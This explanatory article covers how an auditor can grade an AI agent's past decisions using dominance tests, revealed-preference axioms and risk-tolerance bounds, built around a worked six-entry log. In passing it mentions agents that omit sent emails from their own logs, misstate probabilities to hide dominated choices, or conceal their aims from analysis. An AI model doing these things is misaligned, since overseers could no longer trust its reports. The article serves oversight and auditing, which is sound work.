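# Checking an AI agent's past decisions for consistency: dominance, revealed-preference and risk-tolerance tests

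## What a decision history is and what a grader can ask of it

An AI agent that decides repeatedly on someone's behalf leaves a decision history, which is a dated record of the options it had, what it knew, and what it chose. People and companies now let such agents handle purchases, bookings and experiments, often without watching each step, so anyone who later wants to know whether the agent decided well must rely mainly on this record. An auditor can also check it for value drift, a lasting change in what the agent's choices favour, away from what its user wants. Economists have spent more than eighty years devising ways to check a list of choices for consistency, at first to study shoppers whose minds they could not inspect. Their methods may let an auditor catch drift without working out the best choice in every case, though it is less clear how far they can do so.

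A furniture importer that uses an AI system to book its freight illustrates the terms. The AI system is the agent, and the importer is the principal, the person or organisation the agent makes decisions for. The grader is whoever scores those decisions afterwards, whether a person, a program or another model. Here it could be the accountant who reviews the quarter's bookings. The menu is the set of options the agent has at one decision, such as shipping a $15,000 cargo uninsured or paying a $200 premium to insure it.

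Shipping without insurance is a gamble, meaning an option with an uncertain payoff, described by its possible payoffs and their probabilities. Suppose one cargo in a hundred sinks. Compared with insuring, shipping uninsured gains $200 with probability 0.99 and loses $14,800 with probability 0.01. Its expected value is the average of these payoffs, weighted by their probabilities: 0.99 × 200 − 0.01 × 14,800 = $50. On expected value alone, the agent should skip the insurance.

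Utility measures how much an outcome matters to the principal, and it need not be proportional to the money. If losing the cargo would leave the importer unable to pay wages, the importer may count that loss at double its dollar value, as −29,600. Expected utility averages utilities instead of dollar amounts, which here gives 0.99 × 200 − 0.01 × 29,600 = −98. Insuring has a utility of 0, so now the agent should insure. In general, for outcomes xᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, expected value is Σ pᵢxᵢ and expected utility is Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), where u is the principal's utility function.

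The uninsured cargo arrives safely 99 times in 100, whichever way the importer sees it. A grader who looked only at results would mark the decision a success each of those 99 times.

### Why a full grade is hard to get

The thorough way to grade a decision is to compute the expected utility of every option on the menu and subtract that of the chosen option from the highest. The difference is how much expected utility the agent gave up. The grader needs the whole menu, since a missing option may have been the best. The grader also needs the probability of every outcome of every option, as it stood when the agent decided, and the value of every outcome to the principal. A decision with ten options and five outcomes per option requires fifty probabilities and fifty values. A history of 200 such decisions requires 10,000 of each.

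The values are often the hardest part, because the principal may not be able to supply them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. In their experiment, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's choices in 13 new pairs, using either the earlier choices or the instructions. It got 74% right from the choices and 71% from the instructions, and two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The gap is modest, and the instructions worked better for about a quarter of the people. But these were simple lotteries, with the averages and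 the extremes printed next to them. People who struggle to describe their preferences between such lotteries are unlikely to be able to supply a value for every outcome of a year's freight. A principal may also misstate a single limit, such as a tolerance for risk.

A grader might skip the calculation and compare the agent's choices with an answer key. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, finds problems with two kinds of key. Experts have to supply a key of correct choices, but they are expensive and they disagree. Helzner could not produce a credible key of this kind for a study in which language models sorted insurance claims. A key of outcomes is easier to get, but outcomes depend partly on luck and may reflect information that the agent never had. Helzner would accept outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions,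 such as that the decision maker has good incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

Sometimes even the outcome is unclear. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) deals with agents that propose changes to a product, run experiments on them and decide what to deploy. The grader must infer from noisy experiments whether a change helped. The paper's method replaces the answer key with running measures of statistical evidence and uses them to compute upper and lower bounds on a weighted count of the agent's correct decisions. It still requires some evidence of whether the decisions were correct, which a firm that declined an investment last March may not have.

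Luck can also change an agent's later choices through the notes it keeps. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this on 11 language models, using invented tasks that offered two tools of known reliability. In a scripted run, the better tool failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full reliability record and picked a tool for the next run. The models picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson in memory, against 0.4% with an irrelevant note. Most of the effect arose where the record did not state that failures were independent, and switching tools is not clearly an error in that case. The effect stayed under ten percentage points in five of the 11 models. Even so, a grader who finds that an agent's choices shifted in June has to allow for bad luck in May that the agent recorded in its notes.

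### Choices as evidence about other choices

The grader can still test the choices against one another and against the few limits that the principal stated. Helzner calls this an internal standard, in contrast to the external standard of an answer key. "Internal" refers to coherence among the choices, with no assumption about how the agent arrived at them. An agent can be consistent and still disagree with the key on every decision. It can also match the key on one decision and contradict itself elsewhere.

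Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to test AI systems by generating many choice problems and checking the answers for consistency, which requires no labels, outcomes or human feedback. A grader of past decisions cannot choose the menus, and the ones the agent faced in the course of business may never have given it an opportunity to contradict itself.

Consistency is also a weak property, and Andrews stresses that a system can pass every test for it while acting on terrible beliefs and goals. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) reach a related result for a model where the agent may misread the menu. They show that several different rankings of the options can fit the same consistent record, so an agent's recommendations may all suit the principal even though its underlying ranking does not. Without at least one of the stated limits, a grader could therefore certify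 an agent that consistently pursues the wrong thing.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of treating choices as evidence in 1938. Economists of the time explained purchases by the buyer's pursuit of satisfaction, but they could define satisfaction only by pointing to the purchases. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson recalls wanting a hypothesis about prices and quantities that observation could refute. He found that two purchases, made at two different sets of prices, can be enough to show that a buyer is not maximising anything.

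The theory became known as revealed preference. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) says that a buyer who chooses x when y is available, for example because y costs no more, reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson's rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that the buyer should not then reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. Samuelson assumed that an observer could see what the buyer would purchase at every possible price. Sydney Afriat removed that assumption in 1967 with a test for a finite list of purchases, which is all that anyone ever has. Kenneth Arrow had already extended the idea in 1959 from shopping budgets to menus of any kind, so it also applies to an agent choosing among three freight quotes.

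Economists have disagreed ever since about how much a choice reveals. The theory's appeal was that choices, unlike preferences, can be observed, but Hands's history of the subject, *The Road to Rationalization*, finds that economists never agreed on exactly what its empirical content was. For grading an AI agent, it is enough to read "the agent prefers A to B" narrowly, as meaning that the agent chose A when B was available. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), which examines whether personal AI agents recommend more expensive products to users who seem rich, takes the same approach. It treats the agent as a measured function from context and prices to recommendations, and does not assume that the agent has intentions or even a utility function.

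### What the log has to hold

An old objection to revealed preference is that buying an orange does not show what the shopper gave up for it. An agent's log can meet this objection if it lists the options the agent passed over, but ordinary logs often omit them. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compared two kinds of record for the same set of policy decisions. One was the log of a conventional gatekeeper program, which approves or refuses a single proposed action. The other was what Chernov calls a decision artifact, which also holds the candidates, the rules in force and the reasons for rejecting each alternative. An auditor could answer two of six questions from the gatekeeper's log and all six from the artifact. Chernov chose the questions, so the score partly reflects that choice, but an auditor still cannot compare an agent's action with alternatives that the log does not name. *The 2026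 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log the plans that an agent rejected, along with its inputs, actions and outcomes.

The menu in the log should be the one the agent saw. Kops and Tsakas imagine a user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal, because the agent read "economics" more broadly than the user did. An agent may also overlook an available option. If it never opened the attachment containing a cheaper quote, its failure to take that quote is a search fault and reveals no preference. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording which documents entered the model's context, the text it works from, rather than everything it could have looked up. A grader does best with a list of the options that existed and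 a list of those that reached the agent.

The log needs the payoffs and probabilities at the time of each gamble, and the prices and budget at the time of each purchase. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026), writing about AI-run laboratory experiments, combines the goal, the evidence, the candidate actions, their uncertainty or utility, the selected action, any human override and the outcome in one compact record. A grader looking for drift should add the date, the agent's version and the principal's instructions on that day, because otherwise a change in instructions will look like a change in values. The outcome should have its own field so that the grader can judge the choice before reading how it turned out.

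Who writes the log also matters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sent four emails and logged three. No rule applied only to the agent's own log can detect the omission, because the log would look the same if the agent had sent only three emails. An independent gateway that records every outgoing message can detect it. For purchases, bank statements provide a similar independent record. Declined offers usually have no such record, since turning down a gamble moves no money, so a grader who wants to use refusals as evidence needs a system other than the agent to record offers as they arrive.

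### A six-entry log

A grader can run three tests on a log of this kind. The grader can look for dominated choices, where another option on the same menu was at least as good in every respect that counts and better in at least one. The grader can identify these errors without knowing the principal's values. The grader can also look for contradictions between choices using the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which developed from Samuelson's rule. Finally, the grader can work out a range for the agent's risk tolerance from the risks it accepted and declined, and compare that range with the tolerance the principal stated.

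A made-up log, small enough to check by hand, is the worked example for all three. The principal, a firm, has told its agent to apply a risk tolerance of $25,000. Risk tolerance is an amount of money that sets how strongly the agent should avoid risk. The larger it is, the closer the agent should come to maximising expected money. The entries are in date order, and the stated tolerance is the same for all of them.

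| Entry | Menu | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept or decline a 50-50 gamble: win $20,000 or lose $10,000 | Accepts |
| 2 | Accept or decline a 50-50 gamble: win $30,000 or lose $15,000 | Declines |
| 3 | Spend up to $20,000 on service A at $2,000 a unit and service B at $1,000 a unit | Buys 8 A and 4 B |
| 4 | At the same cost, a 50-50 chance of $100 or $40, or a 50-50 chance of $90 or $40 | Takes the chance of $90 or $40 |
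| 5 | Spend up to $20,000 on service A at $1,000 a unit and service B at $2,000 a unit | Buys 4 A and 8 B |
| 6 | Accept or decline a 50-50 gamble: win $60,000 or lose $30,000 | Accepts |

Wins and losses are changes to the firm's cash, and declining a gamble leaves the cash unchanged. The agent knew all the prices and probabilities when it chose. The table omits how the gambles turned out because none of the three tests uses the outcomes.

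## Dominated choices: errors visible without knowing the principal's values

In entry 4 of the log, the agent took an even chance of $90 or $40 and passed over an even chance of $100 or $40 at the same cost. A grader can call this an error without knowing the firm's attitude to risk, because anyone who prefers more money to less would have chosen the second option. With all the checks in this section, the grader faults a choice only when every principal of a certain kind would have preferred another available option. Defining that kind more broadly makes the verdict safer but lets the grader reach one on fewer choices.

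### Better in every state or on every attribute

The check that assumes least compares two options in each state, where a state is one way the uncertain facts could turn out. Option X dominates option Y statewise if xₛ ≥ yₛ in every state s and xₛ > yₛ in at least one, where xₛ and yₛ are the options' payoffs in state s. Suppose the furniture importer's agent has two insurance quotes for a $15,000 cargo. One policy costs $200 and pays $15,000 if the ship sinks, and the other costs $220 and pays $14,500. If the ship arrives, the importer is out $200 with the first policy and $220 with the second. If it sinks, the importer is out $200 with the first and $720 with the second. An agent that buys the second policy has made a mistake however likely the ship is to sink, so the grader needs no probabilities.

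The same comparison works across attributes, such as price and delivery time. Option A dominates option B if aₖ ≥ bₖ on every attribute k, scored so that higher is better, and aₖ > bₖ on at least one. A carrier that charges $1,900 and takes 12 days dominates one that charges $2,100 and takes 14. It does not dominate one that charges $2,600 and takes six, and the grader cannot rank those two without knowing what each day saved is worth to the importer. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British civil servants, puts the dominance check before the step where decision makers state their preferences.

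Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran this check on AI shopping agents in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They showed each agent a page of listings that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper item more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o missed it 25% of the time. A 10% discount cut the failures sharply. Newer models have replaced these, but the design is still useful because the listings differed in nothing else that could have justified the choice.

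### Comparing whole distributions

The log for entry 4 lists the odds of each gamble but not which payoff occurs in which state. If one coin toss decided both gambles, with heads paying the higher prize in each, the rejected gamble dominates statewise. If each gamble had its own coin toss, then one time in four the agent would get $90 when the rejected gamble would have paid $40, so the rejected gamble does not dominate statewise.

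First-order stochastic dominance avoids the difficulty by comparing only the probabilities. Let F(x) be the probability that a gamble pays x or less, known as its cumulative distribution, and let G(x) be the same for a second gamble. The first gamble dominates if F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x and F(x) < G(x) for some x. For entry 4:

| Payoff x | Chance that the rejected gamble pays x or less | Chance that the chosen gamble pays x or less |
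|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $90 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $100 | 1 | 1 |

The rejected gamble is no more likely than the chosen one to pay less than any given sum, and it is less likely to pay less than $100, so the agent chose a dominated option.

McCarl (1996), in *Stochastic Dominance Notes*, derives the rule from expected utility. Integration by parts turns the difference in expected utility between the two gambles into

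∫ u′(x) [G(x) − F(x)] dx,

where u′(x) is the value of one more dollar at payoff x. If more money is always better, u′ is positive everywhere, so the integral is positive whenever the bracket is never negative and sometimes positive. In entry 4 the bracket is 0.5 between $90 and $100 and zero elsewhere. Setting u′ to 1 gives the loss in expected money, which is $5.

The lecture notes *Stochastic dominance* point out that the rule also holds in reverse. If neither distribution dominates, some people who prefer more money will want one gamble and others will want the other. A grader then cannot tell which gamble the principal would prefer without assuming more about the principal.

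Judging gambles by their mean and variance, a common shortcut in finance, can miss even dominated choices. Robison and King (1978), in *Specification of Micro Risk Models for Farm Management and Policy Research*, compared five investment portfolios that a mean-variance rule had recommended for investors of varying caution. One recommended to cautious investors gained $19 on average, with a standard deviation of $284. Another gained $148 on average, with a standard deviation of $387, and first-order dominated it. The rule had penalized the better portfolio for its wider spread. But Robison and King built each distribution from only ten random draws, so the dominance might not have held with more.

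Second-order stochastic dominance adds the assumption that the principal is risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. It compares the accumulated area under the two distributions. The first gamble dominates if

∫₋∞ˣ [G(t) − F(t)] dt ≥ 0 for every x,

with strict inequality for some x. McCarl breaks the calculation into steps that fit a spreadsheet: list the payoffs in order, add up the probabilities, then add up the areas. Take an even chance of $80 or $60 against an even chance of $100 or $40. Both average $70.

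| Payoff x | F(x), for $80 or $60 | G(x), for $100 or $40 | Area under F up to x | Area under G up to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| $80 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| $100 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

The narrower gamble does not first-order dominate the wider one, because its cumulative distribution F is above the wider gamble's distribution G at $80. But the area under F up to any payoff is never larger than the area under G up to the same payoff, so every risk-averse principal prefers the narrower gamble.

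A grader should not assume that a principal is risk-averse. King and Robison, in *Implementing Stochastic Dominance with Respect to a Function*, estimated a range of risk aversion for each of 17 farmers, and for 13 of them the range included risk-seeking preferences at at least one income level. If the principal has stated a risk tolerance, as the firm in the log has, the grader doesn't need to assume one.

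### Using the principal's stated range

One option second-order dominates another only if every risk-averse person, even an absurdly cautious one, would prefer it. Suppose an agent can take contract A, with an even chance of gaining $12,000 or losing $1,000, or contract B, with an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $900. Almost anyone would take A, but its worst outcome is $100 worse, so a sufficiently cautious person would take B. Neither contract therefore dominates. McCarl treats such crossings at the low end of the two distributions as one of the method's main weaknesses.

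In 1977, the economist Jack Meyer published a remedy called stochastic dominance with respect to a function. It uses absolute risk aversion, r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), which is the rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as the payoff rises. Meyer's test determines whether one gamble is at least as good as another for every chooser whose r(x) stays between a lower and an upper bound. First-order dominance is the case with no bounds, and second-order dominance is the case with a lower bound of zero and no upper bound.

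Risk tolerance is the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion, so if the principal states a tolerance between $20,000 and $30,000, the bounds on risk aversion are 1/30,000 and 1/20,000. A grader can then test the choice between contracts A and B by hand. Within these bounds, an extra dollar at the top of the scale ($12,000) is worth at least e^(−13,000/20,000) ≈ 0.52 of an extra dollar at the bottom (−$1,000). Contract A's drawback is a half chance of being $100 worse off, which counts for at most 50. Its advantage is a half chance of being $11,000 better off, which counts for at least 0.52 × 5,500 = 2,860. An agent that took B was therefore wrong for every tolerance in the range, so the grader doesn't need to pick one. With constant risk aversion, a chooser would take B only if its tolerance were below about $890.

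In harder cases a program has to search the choosers whose risk aversion stays within the bounds for the one who likes the first gamble least relative to the second. It works down from the highest payoff. Raising risk aversion at any payoff level lowers the value of all higher payoffs, so the program assigns the upper bound where the higher payoffs favour the first gamble on balance, and the lower bound where they favour the second. If this chooser does not prefer the second gamble, no chooser within the bounds does.

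*Stochastic efficiency analysis with risk aversion bounds: a correction* (Meyer, Richardson and Schumann, 2009) gives an example with risk aversion bounded between 0.1 and 4. Gamble X pays 1 with probability one half, and 2 or 4 with probability one quarter each. Gamble Y pays 3 with probability one half, and 0 or 2 with probability one quarter each. Everyone with constant risk aversion prefers X. But a chooser whose risk aversion is 0.1 below a payoff of 2.83 and 4 above it prefers Y, because most of Y's risk is at the lower payoffs, where that chooser hardly minds risk. Since choosers within the bounds disagree, Meyer's test can't rank the two gambles.

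The correction concerned a simpler method from *Stochastic Efficiency Analysis With Risk Aversion Bounds: A Simplified Approach* (Hardaker and Lien, 2003). A spreadsheet computes each option's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the chooser would value as much as the gamble, at many levels of risk aversion across the stated range. It discards any option that never ranks first. With fixed bounds, this method assumes that each chooser's risk aversion is constant, which Meyer's test does not. In their reply, *Stochastic efficiency analysis with risk aversion bounds: a comment* (2010), Hardaker and Lien accept the correction but say that in real problems the difference seldom changes the answer, and that the loss is almost nothing when it does. The spreadsheet is good enough for flagging suspicious entries. Before calling one an error, a grader should run Meyer's test, because its result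 holds even if the principal's risk aversion varies with the payoff inside the stated range.

A principal may state only a maximum tolerance. For this case, Moss's *Increasing Risk* describes Meyer's one-sided version of the test, which covers everyone at least as cautious as a given chooser. The grader converts the payoffs into that chooser's utilities and runs the second-order check on them. But this version includes absurdly cautious choosers again, so contracts A and B go unranked. It is therefore worth asking the principal for a minimum as well. If none is available, Hardaker and Lien's reply suggests a rough range of 0.5 to 4 for relative risk aversion, which is wealth divided by risk tolerance. For a firm worth $100,000, that means tolerances from $25,000 to $200,000.

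The five checks place different demands on the log and on the principal:

| Check | Needed from the log | Needed from the principal | Not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statewise | Payoffs in each state | More money is better | Probabilities, utilities |
| Attribute-wise | Scores on every attribute that counts | Which direction is better on each | Weights between attributes |
| First-order | Payoffs and probabilities | More money is better | Matching of payoffs to states, utilities |
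| Second-order | Payoffs and probabilities | Risk aversion as well | Degree of risk aversion |
| Meyer's bounded test | Payoffs and probabilities | A range of risk tolerance | An exact tolerance or utility function |

### Menus with no dominated choice

Entry 4 is the only one of the six that a grader can fault by first- or second-order dominance. Entries 1, 2 and 6 each offer a gamble with a positive expected value and a chance of loss, so whether to accept depends on the principal's risk tolerance. In entries 3 and 5 the agent spent its whole budget, so no affordable purchase had more of both services. They become informative only when a grader compares them with each other. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, combine that kind of comparison with first-order dominance in one stricter test.

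King and Robison measured how often each rule could rank the options that people faced in an experiment. First-order dominance ranked none of them, and second-order dominance ranked 7%. They also estimated each person's range of risk aversion from a few questions and applied Meyer's test. With a range based on one question, the test ranked 9% of the choices and excluded the option the person preferred in 2% of cases. With a narrower range based on four questions, it ranked 91% but excluded the preferred option in 28% of cases. Narrowing the range therefore lets the grader judge more decisions, but it also produces more false verdicts unless the principal knows the range that precisely.

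Long menus are more promising, since any other option may dominate the agent's choice. King and Robison cite a study of 48 randomly generated farm plans in which second-order dominance eliminated 28. An agent picking among those plans at random would make a detectable error more than half the time.

When a menu has three or more options, a grader can sometimes fault a choice even if no single option dominates it. Hardaker and Lien's 2003 paper describes how to do this by comparing an option with random mixtures of the others. Suppose P pays $100 or nothing with equal chances, and Q pays $60 for certain. Z pays $100 with probability 0.2, $55 with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing. Neither P nor Q dominates Z, but a coin toss between them does, because it pays $100 with probability 0.25, $60 with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing. The coin toss's expected utility is the average of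 P's and Q's, so at least one of them must be better than Z. An agent that chose Z therefore made a mistake, even if the grader cannot tell whether it should have chosen P or Q.

### Choices that only look dominated

Entry 4 might still have a good explanation. Perhaps the $100 gamble paid out after 90 days and the $90 gamble the next morning, or the $100 gamble required the firm to accept legal liability. If the log records only the monetary payoffs, the grader could fault an agent that served its principal well. Robison and King saw the same problem in studies of farmers, where economists usually related preferences to wealth alone and ignored other goals.

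This objection is serious because an unlogged attribute could excuse any dominated choice. The grader can partly answer it by checking whether the attribute appears in the principal's instructions or in a record made before the choice. The grader can also check other decisions, since an agent that gave up $5 of expected value for faster payment should value speed in comparable decisions too. An explanation deserves little weight if the agent first gives it when the grader asks and it fits only entry 4.

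An attribute in the log may also be the wrong one to judge by. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 language models in over 80,000 trials and found that the models treated customer ratings as nearly decisive, although ratings often track product quality poorly. A grader who relies on ratings in the same way would fault an agent for buying a better-made lamp with 4.5 stars over a worse one with 4.6.

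The principal's other business can also affect which gamble is better. Suppose the agent's gamble in entry 4 paid $90 when another of the firm's contracts lost $10,000 and $40 when that contract gained $10,000, while the rejected gamble depended on an unrelated coin flip. At the firm's stated risk tolerance of $25,000, the agent's choice would be worth about $4.50 more than the alternative, because it pays most when the firm most needs the money. Only the statewise check avoids this problem. Hardaker and Lien (2003) warn against ranking gambles one at a time when the chooser can combine them. McCarl's solution is to list the combinations as separate options, so if the agent could have split a shipment between two carriers, the possible splits should be listed too.

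The probabilities may also be wrong. McCarl's example is judging a crop from five years of yields. Hardaker and Lien, in their 2010 reply, say that good probabilities almost always matter much more than the choice of method. If the agent logged the probabilities itself, a dominated choice is at least an error by its own figures. But an agent could keep a dominated choice from being detected by misstating the probabilities, so the grader should check a sample of them against another source.

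### Why one dominated choice does not show drift

Even if entry 4 is an error, it is weak evidence about the agent's values, because the agent may have misread a number. In the shopping experiments, Allouah and colleagues found that the models favoured products in the top row of the page, and that asking them to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. People also choose dominated options without any change in what they want.

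A record with no dominated choices doesn't rule out drift either. An agent that maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less will never take a first-order dominated option, whatever its utility function. Suppose the agent's risk tolerance fell from $25,000 to $2,500 in June. It would start declining gambles that the firm wanted, yet it would take no first- or second-order dominated option before or after the change. Meyer's test can detect this drift, because $2,500 is outside any reasonable range around the stated tolerance, but only if the menus include a choice that an agent would make differently at the two tolerances. The choice between contracts A and B would not reveal the drift, since the agent takes A at either tolerance.

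Repeated dominated choices are more informative if they have something in common. If an agent starts paying more for slower shipping in June, and chooses the same carrier each time, the attribute missing from the log may be the carrier itself. The grader should then find out why the agent has come to favour that carrier.

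## Contradictions between choices: the generalized axiom of revealed preference

In entry 3 of the log, the agent spent $20,000 on 8 units of service A at $2,000 each and 4 units of service B at $1,000 each. By entry 5 the two prices had swapped, and the agent spent the same amount on 4 units of A and 8 units of B. Both times, it bought more units of whichever service was more expensive.

At entry 3's prices, the bundle from entry 5 would have cost $16,000 (4 × 2,000 + 8 × 1,000), leaving the agent $4,000 for two more units of A. By buying 8 A and 4 B instead, the agent showed that it ranks that bundle at least as high as 6 A and 8 B, and therefore higher than 4 A and 8 B. Its purchase in entry 5 implies the opposite ranking, because the bundle from entry 3 would also have cost $16,000 at entry 5's prices, leaving enough for two more units of B. A principal who prefers more of each service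 to less, and whose needs stayed the same between the two dates, could not have wanted both purchases. The grader can conclude this without knowing what either service is worth to the firm.

### Chains of choices

Let pₜ be the prices at entry t and xₜ the bundle the agent bought, so that pₜ·xₛ is what the bundle from entry s would have cost at entry t. Bundle xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning the agent could have afforded xₛ when it bought xₜ. The preference is strict if xₛ would have cost less. Bundle xₜ is indirectly revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of direct preferences leads from xₜ to xₛ. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if xₜ is directly or indirectly revealed preferred to xₛ, then xₛ is not directly and strictly revealed preferred to xₜ.

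With only two goods, comparing the purchases in pairs finds every violation, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note in their survey of the field. With three goods it may not:

| Month | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | 10 A |
| February | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 10 B |
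| March | $1,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | 10 C |

The agent spends $20,000 each month. In January it buys 10 A when 10 B would have cost $10,000, in February it buys 10 B when 10 C would have cost $10,000, and in March it buys 10 C when 10 A would have cost $10,000. It has therefore ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each month the third bundle would have cost $30,000, which is more than the agent spent, so no two months contradict each other and a grader who checked only pairs of months would pass the agent.

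### What a pass means

Afriat's theorem explains why a grader of purchases can concentrate on this one rule. In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues prove, the following statements about a finite list of purchases are equivalent:

1. Some preference ranks every purchase at least as high as anything else the buyer could have afforded, and always ranks some slightly different bundle higher than any given one.
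2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0, one pair for each purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best the buyer could afford.

The condition at the end of the first statement is needed because a buyer indifferent between all bundles would fit any record.

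In the third statement's inequalities, uₜ can be read as the utility of the bundle bought at entry t, and λₜ as the utility of one more dollar there. If another bundle would have cost less at entry t, its utility must be lower than uₜ by at least λₜ times the saving. For the log, this requires u₅ ≤ u₃ − 4,000λ₃ and u₃ ≤ u₅ − 4,000λ₅. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −4,000(λ₃ + λ₅), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

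When the inequalities do have a solution, it yields a utility function that fits the record:

U(x) = minₜ {uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ)}.

Suppose the agent had bought 4 A and 12 B in entry 3, and 12 A and 4 B in entry 5. Each bundle would have cost $28,000 at the other entry's prices, more than the $20,000 the agent spent, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two bundles. Setting both u's to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities. The resulting utility of a bundle is its cost at entry 3's prices or entry 5's prices, whichever is lower, minus 20,000.

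Many other functions would fit those two purchases equally well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) uses the theorem to try to infer from outside what an automated agent, a radar that adapts its signals to its target, is maximising. The method produces a set of possible utility functions, because a single estimate would be arbitrary. Krishnamurthy also considers how to design a radar that hides its utility function from such analysis, so an agent's record may not reveal its aims if the agent has a reason to conceal them.

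The theorem implies, as Andrews points out, that if an agent's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of those purchases could show that it fails to maximise a utility function. But an agent that always spends its whole budget cannot violate GARP if relative prices never change. How often aimless choices would pass therefore depends on the menus.

### Finding a cycle in a long log

A program can check GARP in three steps:

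1. Treat each entry as a point, and draw an arrow from t to s if the agent could have afforded xₛ when it bought xₜ. Mark the arrow as strict if xₛ would have cost less.
2. Close the graph under chains. Wherever arrows lead from t to s and from s to r, add one from t to r.
3. Look for a pair of entries where an arrow leads from t to s and a strict arrow from the first step leads from s back to t. Any such pair is a violation.

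The second step takes the longest. With the standard method, the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of entries, reaching about eight million for 200 purchases. In *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma give a faster method, which sorts the entries into groups where every entry can be reached from every other by following arrows. GARP fails exactly when one of these groups contains a strict arrow. The number of operations grows with the square of the number of entries, reaching about 40,000 for 200 purchases, and they prove that no method can do better than n log n, where n is the number of entries. The groups also show a grader which entries to examine together.

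The grader can also solve Afriat's inequalities directly. Krishnamurthy gives the size of the problem as n² constraints on 2n unknowns, so 200 purchases produce 40,000 constraints on 400 unknowns. The solution provides a utility function that the grader can inspect. With either method, the grader takes the prices and quantities from the log and doesn't have to supply any probabilities or values.

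### Measuring the size of a contradiction

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one misread price in a year of purchases can make a record fail. Economists have therefore devised indices that measure how badly a record fails.

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the largest factor e for which the contradictions disappear when we multiply every budget by e. After this scaling, bundle xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e(pₜ·xₜ). In entries 3 and 5, a factor of 0.8 cuts each budget to $16,000, exactly what the other bundle would have cost, so no strict preference remains. At any higher factor both preferences are strict, so the CCEI is 0.8.

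A program can find the CCEI by repeatedly trying a factor, checking GARP, and halving the remaining range. Ten checks locate it to within 0.001. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues give an exact method in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*. Its running time grows faster than the square of the number of entries but more slowly than the cube.

The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the entries that together satisfy GARP. For entries 3 and 5 it is one half, because removing either entry ends the contradiction. The index doesn't show which of the two was the mistake. But it doesn't use a budget, so *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) prefers it to the CCEI for survey choices where "more" is not always better. The index is harder to compute than the CCEI. Cherchye and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor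 of the right answer unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The money pump index puts the contradiction in dollars. A trader who could deal at both sets of prices could buy each of the agent's bundles where it costs $16,000 and sell it to the agent for $20,000. The trader would make $8,000 on the $40,000 that the agent spent, so the index is 0.2. For a cycle of m purchases, it is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₘ·(xₘ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₘ·xₘ).

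A long record can contain many cycles, and researchers usually report the average over all of them. In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) gives an example of three purchases that contain three cycles, with values of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2 and an average of about 0.19. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone, which is too many to list, so Kader samples small sets of cycles from which a program could build all the others. Applied to the grocery purchases of 396 households that violated GARP, the method took seconds, and its results came close to the average over cycles of at most four purchases. For most logs, a grader could therefore use only the short cycles.

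| Index | What it measures | Entries 3 and 5 | Work for a long record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | How far all budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear | 0.8 | Light |
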